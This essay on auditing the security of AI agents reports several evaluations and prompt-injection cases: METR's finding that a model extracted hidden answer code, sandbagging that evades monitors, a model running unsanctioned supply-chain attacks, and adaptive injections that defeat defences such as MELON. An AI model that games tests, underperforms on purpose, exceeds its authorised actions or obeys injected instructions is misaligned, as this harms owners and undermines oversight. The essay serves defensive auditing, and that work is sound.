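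If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the same model would have scored 0 out of 12. The older GPT-6 Astra also solved all 11 runs it completed, but its median time was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of those successes into failures. Both results are estimates, because a model that knew about the limit might have worked differently. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million that AISI allowed per task in an earlier cyber suite, described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

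Zero Energy also had a misconfiguration that "gave the models more access to internal systems" at the start than AISI intended, according to the institute, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models were supposed to start outside the network but started partly inside it. The result is therefore good evidence of what they can do once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could get one.

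GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI cautioned that better software around the models, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The failures are evidence that the model is less skilled than its successors, but they don't show that nobody could get it to succeed.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI reported in 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed, can underperform in ways that escape monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This leaves open whether Astra ever does so unprompted, but an auditor who relies on a low score now needs some reason to think the model was trying.

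### When cheating counts as success

Successes can be ambiguous too. In June 2026 the research non-profit METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it isn't how long the model can keep running. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

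GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of what the model could do depended on how METR treated these attempts.

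| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The highest gives the model credit for finding answers that wouldn't be available in a real software project. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

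How to score an unintended solution depends on what the auditor wants to know. If an audit tests whether an agent can build an accounting program, copying a hidden answer is a failure. But if it tests whether the agent can get hold of a protected file, reaching the file through an unexpected bug is a success, because a thief wouldn't care that the route was unintended. The auditor has to write down what is being tested before the test starts, because otherwise the choice of scoring rule can produce almost any result.

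A security auditor should also report the cheating itself, because it is evidence that the model can find weaknesses in the software around it and will sometimes use them. Besides METR's case, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on its own time-horizon figure.

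### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A model that can attack something won't necessarily do so. Testers measure propensity, what a system tends to do unprompted, by giving the system opportunities and counting how often it takes them.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, after agents in several live-internet tests had attacked systems that were off limits. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the replies to every tool call, so GPT-6 Astra's actions could not reach a real network. The cyber classifiers were off, and nobody asked the model to attack anything outside the test.

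Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the institute's results. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people's systems depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

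OpenAI's card records the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% must come from different runs than the 29.2%, or from a different way of counting them. A few words in the instructions reduced the rate about thirtyfold, although Astra was no less skilled in the second set. A propensity figure therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the instructions.

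The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may partly reflect a difference in skill, because an attack counted only if the model completed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have sometimes tried and failed. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since AISI said that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models.

A model's propensity to misbehave also varies with the task. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. This time GPT-6 Astra did better, with 34 flags to GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. One model can therefore be more likely than another to overstep in a hard hacking exercise but less likely to in everyday programming. An auditor of an invoice assistant would learn more from replaying past invoice work than from either result.

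In both simulations, the model may recognise that the environment is simulated, which AISI named as the main limitation of its results. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour with real ones.

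Even so, the simulation supports an audit built around C. Nobody had authorised the attacks, and no attacker had caused them, so they lie outside both I and A(t). An audit limited to what attackers can achieve would have excluded them.

### Safeguards that may or may not hold

The usual complaint about capability findings is that they exaggerate the danger. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, whereas customers who use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's ordinary service get a model with classifiers and monitoring. The simulated company also had no security team watching for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

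This is a fair objection to quoting a result obtained with safeguards off as though it described the product, but it is a poor reason not to measure. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre first thought them useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. Its testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An auditor who stopped at the first assessment would have wrongly reported that the safeguards held.

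The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A company can also switch a filter off by mistake, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

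An audit should test the system with its safeguards on and again with them off, and report both results. The first result describes the product as it stands, and the second describes what the owner would face if the safeguards failed. The difference between the two results shows how heavily the owner depends on the safeguards.

Most owners will get more from measuring what their system can access than from measuring the model's skill. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. A company with an invoice assistant can't do the same, but it can read what AISI and the model's developer publish about the model's skill. Only the company can list its own tokens, mailboxes and leftover tools. It can also delete a tool in an afternoon, whereas it can't make the model less skilled.

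A list of everything the assistant can do still doesn't help the owner much in deciding what to fix first. Suppose the assistant can delete the supplier records only when the finance director types the command at a terminal in the office, but can pay a stranger $480 whenever the right email arrives. Both outcomes are in C. The deletion might do the company more harm, but anyone can send the email.

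## The case for testing what an attacker can make a system do

A thief who wants money from the company with the invoice assistant looks for the easiest way to get $480 into an account the thief controls. The thief doesn't care what the assistant's specification allows and has no reason to explore everything the assistant can do. An audit built around A(t), the outcomes that a particular attacker t can cause, also looks for the easiest attack, so it gives the stranger's email priority over the deletion that only the finance director can order.

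An audit should test what an attacker can make a system do because that is how owners lose money and data. Attackers choose their methods by how much effort and money they take, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues saw repeatedly at Microsoft. They cite a study of webpages that had evaded an automated phishing detector, which found that the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or stretched logos and had not used the mathematical methods that dominate the research literature.

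One of Microsoft's cases involved a video-processing service built on generative AI. The testers found that it ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, and that a specially made video file could get the service to contact internal systems closed to outsiders. The flaw did not involve the AI model. An auditor who measured only the model's skill, or checked only whether the AI features worked as specified, would have missed it.

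### Working backwards from the damage

Bullwinkel and colleagues analyse attacks under five headings, which they illustrate with an assistant that summarises email. The system is the assistant, and the actor is a scammer. The tactics and techniques are the steps the scammer takes, in this case sending an email with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's poor ability to distinguish instructions from data. The impact is whatever happens when the user clicks the link, such as data theft or malware installation.

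Separating weakness from impact is useful because engineers repair the weakness, while the owner uses the impact to decide how urgent the repair is. One weakness can also lead to several impacts.

Impact comes last in the list, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact and working backwards, because testers who start from a list of attack techniques are less likely to find anything that matters in practice. Testers of the invoice assistant might reason as follows.

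1. The damage is that $480 arrives in a stranger's account.
2. The payment service must accept that account, and it takes account numbers from the supplier records.
3. Something must put the stranger's account number into those records, and the assistant can edit them.
4. The assistant edits them when a supplier's email mentions new bank details.
5. A stranger can send an email that looks like a supplier's.

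The testers can try each step of the attack, and the owner can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Testers who started from a list of prompt-injection techniques might have spent the week making the assistant write rude text and never tested this attack.

Working backwards can also lead testers to combine weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, the testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to learn about the application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that got the model to write a script using those functions, and running the script sent private user data out of the system. If the testers had stopped after getting a list of function names, it would probably have counted as a minor leak.

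This method still needs some knowledge of C, everything the system can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions hidden in base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. A large model may decode and follow them, but a small one may be unable to decode them, in which case testing it with encoded attacks would waste time.

### Treating the model as the attacker

Working backwards depends on somebody thinking of the damage and then of the route. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends a method that needs less imagination, which is to treat the language model itself as a potential attacker. The auditor assumes that someone has already tricked the model and lists every asset it can then read, change or use up, including data, internal interfaces, secrets in the model's instructions and the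 computing power that runs it. Anything on the list that the attacker shouldn't have is a finding.

The list for a stranger who emails the invoice assistant would cover everything the assistant can reach, including the leftover tool for raising the payment limit.

A sequel, NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, explains when to make this assumption. A model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted source of its input. If the input combines the developer's instructions, a user's request and a stranger's product review, the model's output should be trusted only as much as the reviewer. The same applies to a second model that takes the first one's output as input.

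The auditor has to follow an attacker's text through the whole system. If an assistant copies a line from the attacker's email into a supplier's notes, and a session with permission to make payments reads those notes a week later, the attacker's text has reached that session too.

NCC Group compares the model to an overconfident intern. A manager sends the intern to collect a payment from a dishonest company, which persuades the intern to send it money instead. Better training would make this less likely. NCC Group's remedy is to put a comptroller between the intern and the company, so that the intern plans the work but never reads the company's messages or moves the money. In software, the comptroller is ordinary code with fixed rules.

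The method supplies an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. Let R(t) be the outcomes open to a fully steered model in any session that attacker t's text can reach. Let F(t) be the outcomes that testers have actually produced with no more than t's resources. If the attacker works only through the model's inputs, then

F(t) ⊆ A(t) ⊆ R(t).

Attack tests enlarge F(t), and tighter permissions shrink R(t). Bullwinkel and colleagues agree with NCC Group about the upper limit. They advise assuming that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and reveal any private information in that input.

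The drawback of this assumption is that it gives no way to rank two systems with the same permissions. One assistant might obey half the malicious emails it receives and another only one in a million, but both would get the same list of findings. An owner who runs both and can fix only one this month needs somebody to attack them to find out which to fix.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

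An auditor can check for the risk of data theft more quickly by asking whether one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison (2025) warned against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

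The channel for sending out stolen data is easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a website, or show the user a link to click, can pass stolen data to whoever runs the site. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this problem, and says that vendors usually fixed it by closing the channel.

A stranger could get a rival supplier's prices out of the invoice assistant because it has all three permissions. Most commercial agents seem to have them too. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports on a 2026 assessment of 100 production agents, which found the combination in 98% of them. That figure doesn't measure how many of these agents an attacker could actually steal data from, because some have defences that make theft harder. But the assessors found independent verification for only 17% of the defences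 they credited, so buyers often have little evidence that those defences work.

The $480 theft doesn't quite fit Willison's description, because no private data has to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers it by widening two of the conditions. The second becomes access to sensitive systems or private data. The third becomes the ability to communicate externally or to change state, which means to do something with a lasting effect, such as making a payment. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in a session, unless a person or some other reliable check approves its actions.

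The assistant's owner could then let it read mail only from trusted suppliers, remove its access to payments and supplier records, or require an employee's approval before it pays anyone or sends mail. The first option can still fail, because a thief who breaks into a supplier's mailbox can send mail from a trusted address.

Meta says that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. Auditors can best use it as a quick screen to find where attack testing is worth the money.

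### Choosing the attacker

An owner learns very little from a report that no attack succeeded unless it also describes the attacker. The result depends on what the attacker could access, what they knew, how many attempts they had and whether they could learn from failure.

An attacker's access to an asset can be partial. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) separates four ways of reading an asset: reading all of it, reading part of it, inferring its properties indirectly, and only observing when the system uses it. The paper also grades tampering. An attacker who can rewrite one tool's description can add to the model's input but can't rewrite all of it. Similarly, the stranger who emails the assistant fully controls one message, which adds to the input and gives the stranger some influence over the output. Writing in an audit report that this attacker "controls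 the input" would be an exaggeration, since the stranger can't delete the owner's instructions.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge helps an attacker against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If any tool call appears in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the data, and MELON raises an alarm.

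An automated attack with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker full details of the defence. It soon began to write injected text that asked for the malicious action in normal use but for a plain summary during MELON's second run, which uses a summarising task. That run then looked harmless, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system's defences work, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks. In MELON's case, the design was already public. Brauchler favours giving penetration testers the system's architecture and the model's instructions because they get more done for the same money. A typical outside attacker may know less than these testers, so the audit report has to state what help they had.

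### What fifty attempts are worth

Suppose a malicious email has a 2% chance of working, and the attacker can send 50 of them. The formula behind pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, puts the chance of at least one success at 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The same assistant would therefore have a 2% attack success rate in an audit that allowed one attempt and about 64% in an audit that allowed 50.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. In practice neither is usually true.

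Suppose the 2% is an average over 50 companies, where one company's assistant always obeys the email and the other 49 never do. An attacker who picks a company at random and sends it 50 copies still has only a 2% chance of success. More generally, the formula overestimates the effect of repetition whenever the true chance varies from target to target. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, the average chance of surviving k attempts is at least as high as the figure calculated from the average p.

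*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes experiments in which testers planted instructions for five malicious tasks in data that an agent would read. On average, the attacks worked 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% when the testers had 25 attempts. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been far harder than the average suggests.

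The five tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which had a high success rate, was to download and run a malicious program that could give the attacker a base for further attacks. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately as well as the average.

Repeating one message can also be less effective for an attacker than varying it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a test on a small open model in which attempts with different prompts were close to independent, with a 99.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Resending the same prompt lowered this to 93.6%. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap. The model also complied so readily that both methods nearly always succeeded, so the difference could be larger or smaller on a stronger model.

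An attacker who sees the first email fail can write a better one, and by the fiftieth may have much more than a 2% chance of success. The owner can learn too, perhaps by blocking the sender after the third strange message, which stops the other 47. The formula is good enough for a first estimate, but a test should reproduce the sequence of attempts that the stated attacker could really make, including any replies or errors they would see.

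### One competition, several success rates

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker eventually reaches. The two can differ widely, as a large competition in late 2025 showed. Gray Swan, which organises such contests, invited people to attack agents built on 13 leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In each scenario, a participant wrote the text for one place in the agent's data, such as an email or a file. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide what had happened in its final answer to the user.

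Participants broke every model at least once. The most and least resistant compare as follows.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable when counted by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when counted by scenarios. Counting attempts suits an owner whose attacker gets only one chance, while counting scenarios suits an owner whose attacker can keep trying.

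The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its answer met the other conditions, chiefly concealment. The 16% figure is the better one if the company's bank can't reverse a payment, because it then hardly matters whether the assistant mentions the theft afterwards.

The participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. This is a little too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners. A team of experts with the same information could have achieved higher rates.

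An attacker can also start with attacks that have already worked for other people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and a little over 3% succeeded. The organisers then used the data to build a benchmark, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. The 3% rate comes from people who were still searching for attacks that worked, so it is a poor guide to how often someone who already has a collection of them would succeed.

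Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat a resistant model are the most useful to collect. They reran a sample of successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Testers with little time could therefore reuse attacks already developed against a tougher model.

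### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every system. It is cheap to run and lets buyers compare products, but a developer can prepare for it, sometimes by training a model on the attacks in the test. Adaptive attackers study the particular system they are targeting and change their method when an attack fails.

CAISI compared standard attacks with new ones on AgentDojo, a public test framework that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of these worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks. On the office tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack worked 81% of the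 time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, so they exploited a weakness in the agent and not just a quirk of a few tasks.

Nasr and colleagues did the same to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks that repeatedly generated malicious text, tested it on the defended system and revised the most promising versions. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Three of the defences show the contrast with fixed tests.

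| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to remind the agent of it. This didn't stop the attack that Nasr and colleagues published, which presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request therefore gave the agent more reason to take that step.

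Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. An auditor who relies on an automated attack tool may therefore miss attacks that a group of people would find.

These results are strong evidence against trusting a fixed test, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a particular company. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. An attacker with less computing power and time might fail where they succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also say that detectors, which screen text before or after the model handles it, remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

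Test organisers have also started to adapt. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times in 2026, and has since opened a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods.

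### When testing can stop

If the tests must keep changing, it isn't obvious when an auditor has tested enough. Testers can always write one more email. If none of their emails works, the assistant may be secure, or the testers may be bad at writing malicious emails. Nasr and colleagues concede that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The competition's results partly support this objection. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and were still succeeding at much the same rate at the end. Some of these successes were probably reworded versions of earlier attacks, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the steady rate doesn't prove that participants kept finding new weaknesses. But it suggests that a few hundred failed attempts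 on a model like this would be weak evidence of safety.

One reply is that an audit doesn't have to show that no attack could ever succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The auditor can set the attacker's budget in advance, spend all of it and then stop. The audit's conclusion covers that attacker and that budget, much as a Common Criteria evaluation covers attackers up to a stated grade.

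*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) applies this idea to automated attackers. Eight teams of two AI agents attack each scenario, and each agent may test its attacks up to 20 times, for a maximum of 320 tests. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds. A result for k = 150 is well defined, and other researchers can repeat the test. The experiments on Google's Gemini models ran without safety classifiers or other defences outside the model, so the results show how well the models themselves resist attack, not how well Google's products do.

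A limit on the number of attempts doesn't specify the attacker's skill, and 150 attempts by a practised team are a stronger test than 150 by a novice. The auditor therefore has to describe the people or software that made the attempts.

An attack that would lose money against one customer can also be profitable against many. The invoice assistant can pay $480 four times a day, so an attacker who spent $5,000 developing an attack might steal only $1,920 from one company. But if 1,000 companies use the same assistant and one email works on all of them, the attack costs $5 per company. This appears realistic given the competition, where Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A budget based on what one customer could lose is therefore too small for a product that many customers use.

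A testing budget also has to cover more than one round. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models with what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which testers attack, developers repair the weaknesses, and testers attack again. Later rounds matter because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

Permission limits are the better reply to the objection because they can hold however many attempts the attacker makes. The payment service could, for example, accept only account numbers that an employee had approved in a separate system that the assistant couldn't change. The auditor could then check that limit by examining one rule and trying to get round it, which is a finite task.

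*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports that when the only defence was a warning in the model's instructions, the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts fell from 99.8% to 99.5%. With enforcement outside the model, the chance was 30.7% under one design and 7.7% under another, regardless of how readily the model obeyed malicious instructions. Even 7.7% is well above zero, so the auditor still has to attack controls that sit outside the model.

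Permission limits work less well when the owner wants outsiders to influence the system. The invoice assistant, for example, has to read and answer suppliers' emails. The owner can still limit what each email can reach. NCC Group recommends that a function called by a model run with the authority of the user the model is serving. By the same logic, a session that answers a supplier could open only that supplier's records, which would keep a rival's prices out of reach. But the supplier could still try to persuade the assistant to confirm an earlier payment date than the company had agreed. The assistant needs the same records to answer honestly, so limiting access further wouldn't prevent this, and the only way to find out how often it works is to have somebody try it.

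## Whether testing the model alone is enough

Testers trying to get the invoice assistant to confirm a wrong payment date can attack the whole assistant, including its mailbox, records and payment service. They can also send the same messages to the language model alone, which is quicker and puts nobody's money at risk. Auditors disagree strongly about which to do. Developers mostly publish test results for models, but the companies that buy those models need to know how secure their whole systems are. If a model's results also hold for the system built on it, the assistant's owner can rely largely on tests that somebody else has paid for.

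### What the model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudster emails people to get them to open a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the linked web page, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails.

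A fraudster chooses what the model sees and can always leave out anything that would reveal the purpose. The model must then either help some fraudsters or turn away many honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about propaganda. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who could add the misleading context afterwards.

Their essay is about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, which is the bigger worry for an invoice assistant. Part of the argument still applies. An email announcing a supplier's new address is routine if the supplier wrote it and fraudulent if a thief did. The two emails could be identical, and then the model couldn't tell them apart, however well it read them. But the owner of an invoice assistant decides what else the model sees, and could have an employee phone the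 supplier on a number already on file and record the answer where the model can read it. Testing the model alone would miss the benefit of that check.

A simpler reason to test more than the model is that the system's permissions are not part of it. If a system can only read invoices, its model can't make a payment even if it obeys every malicious instruction it receives.

Attackers also use ordinary software flaws, as Microsoft's testers did with an outdated video program. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it runs through the AI. They draw on a review of red-teaming research that covered 69 papers on conventional security teams and 99 on AI teams. None of the 69 recorded an attack on an AI component. All of the 99 did, but none reported exploiting ordinary software. Research papers are an imperfect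 guide to what commercial testers do, but these findings suggest that a company that hires only one kind of specialist could leave either the AI components or the ordinary software in its assistant untested.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

An auditor might try to deal with this by testing the model, the mail software and the records software separately, and might conclude that the assistant was safe if all three passed. Computer scientists examined this kind of inference in the 1980s for systems that hold secrets.

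A system has noninterference, roughly, if people without access to its secret inputs can't learn anything about those inputs from what it shows them. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting systems that each have a property of this kind can produce a system that lacks it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Program A holds a secret number *s*, which is 1 if the company plans to accept a bid and 0 if it doesn't. Programs A and B each toss a coin and record the result, *a* for A and *b* for B, as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. They exchange results over a private line, and then each makes a public announcement.

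- A announces whether *s* + *a* + *b* is odd or even.
- B announces whether *a* + *b* is odd or even.

A's announcement on its own reveals nothing. Whatever *s* and *b* are, A's coin makes "odd" and "even" equally likely. B's announcement is just as uninformative about the number it received from A. But an outsider who hears both can compare them. If they match, *s* is 0, and if they differ, *s* is 1, because

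(*s* + *a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*) = *s*.

Each program used a coin toss to mask its information. After the programs exchanged results, both had the same mask, *a* + *b*, which cancels out.

The leak comes from the two-way exchange. If A sent its result to B and got nothing back, A would announce the parity of *s* + *a* and B would announce the parity of *a* + *b*. By comparing them, the outsider would learn only the parity of *s* + *b*, which hides *s* because *b* is still a secret coin toss. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved the general result, which McCullough had conjectured, that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it.

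Stricter properties can still hold under feedback without special treatment. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes one called restrictiveness. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* proposes a simpler one, separability, but it suits only systems in which public events can't affect secret ones, which rules out an assistant that acts on strangers' emails.

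AI agents contain a lot of feedback, because the model calls a tool, reads the result and then decides what to call next. The theorems show that a system isn't necessarily safe just because every part passed, even when each part comes with a mathematical proof. They don't predict how often such agents fail, since nobody has shown that a language model satisfies anything as exact as noninterference.

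The invoice assistant could fail in a similar way without any coin tosses. Suppose its mail software sends a supplier's monthly statement only to the address on file, and its records software accepts any properly formatted change of address. The model, tested alone, refuses every request to send one supplier's statement to somebody else. A stranger then writes in a supplier's name to give a new address, and the assistant updates the file and sends the next statement to the stranger. All three parts behaved as they had in their tests. The mail software's rule protects suppliers only if strangers can't change the address on file, and nobody had tested whether they could.

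Conversely, designers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls, as Sinha and colleagues point out. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an image recogniser that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The recogniser can't send an email or delete a file, however clever the model inside it is.

This is right about actions, but a restricted output can still leak information. If the model could read a 128-bit secret key and an attacker could steer its answers, 128 questions would be enough to extract the key. The auditor therefore has to check what the model can read as well as what it can output.

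### Mistaking a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from one part. The auditor may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may test one configuration while customers use another, because someone has since enabled a tool or loosened a filter. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but contribute to harm once software links its tool calls together. A company may also protect its public service well but protect its stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly.

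An auditor who tests the complete system can still make the last error. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's filters, so even a perfect test of that service would miss the danger. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. They recommend auditing the whole company, which suits a model developer, but the invoice assistant's owner can't inspect the developer's data centres and has to rely on someone who can.

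### What a model test can settle

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to put safeguards in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is less sweeping than its title. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it because a model can't know whether the subject consented. Even so, they call a ban on all nudity a worthwhile trade-off and say developers can try to enforce it in the model.

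This concession helps O'Keefe, because it means missing context doesn't rule out a safeguard in the model. Whether such a safeguard is acceptable depends on how much honest use would be lost if the model refused the whole category. Many developers accept that loss for nudity, but it would be intolerable for email.

Testing the model is also worthwhile regardless of where the safeguards go. A developer can't foresee every system that customers will build. Ten optional tools, each on or off, allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, even before customers write instructions or connect a mailbox. All these systems inherit the model's weaknesses, so finding a weakness once can help all of them.

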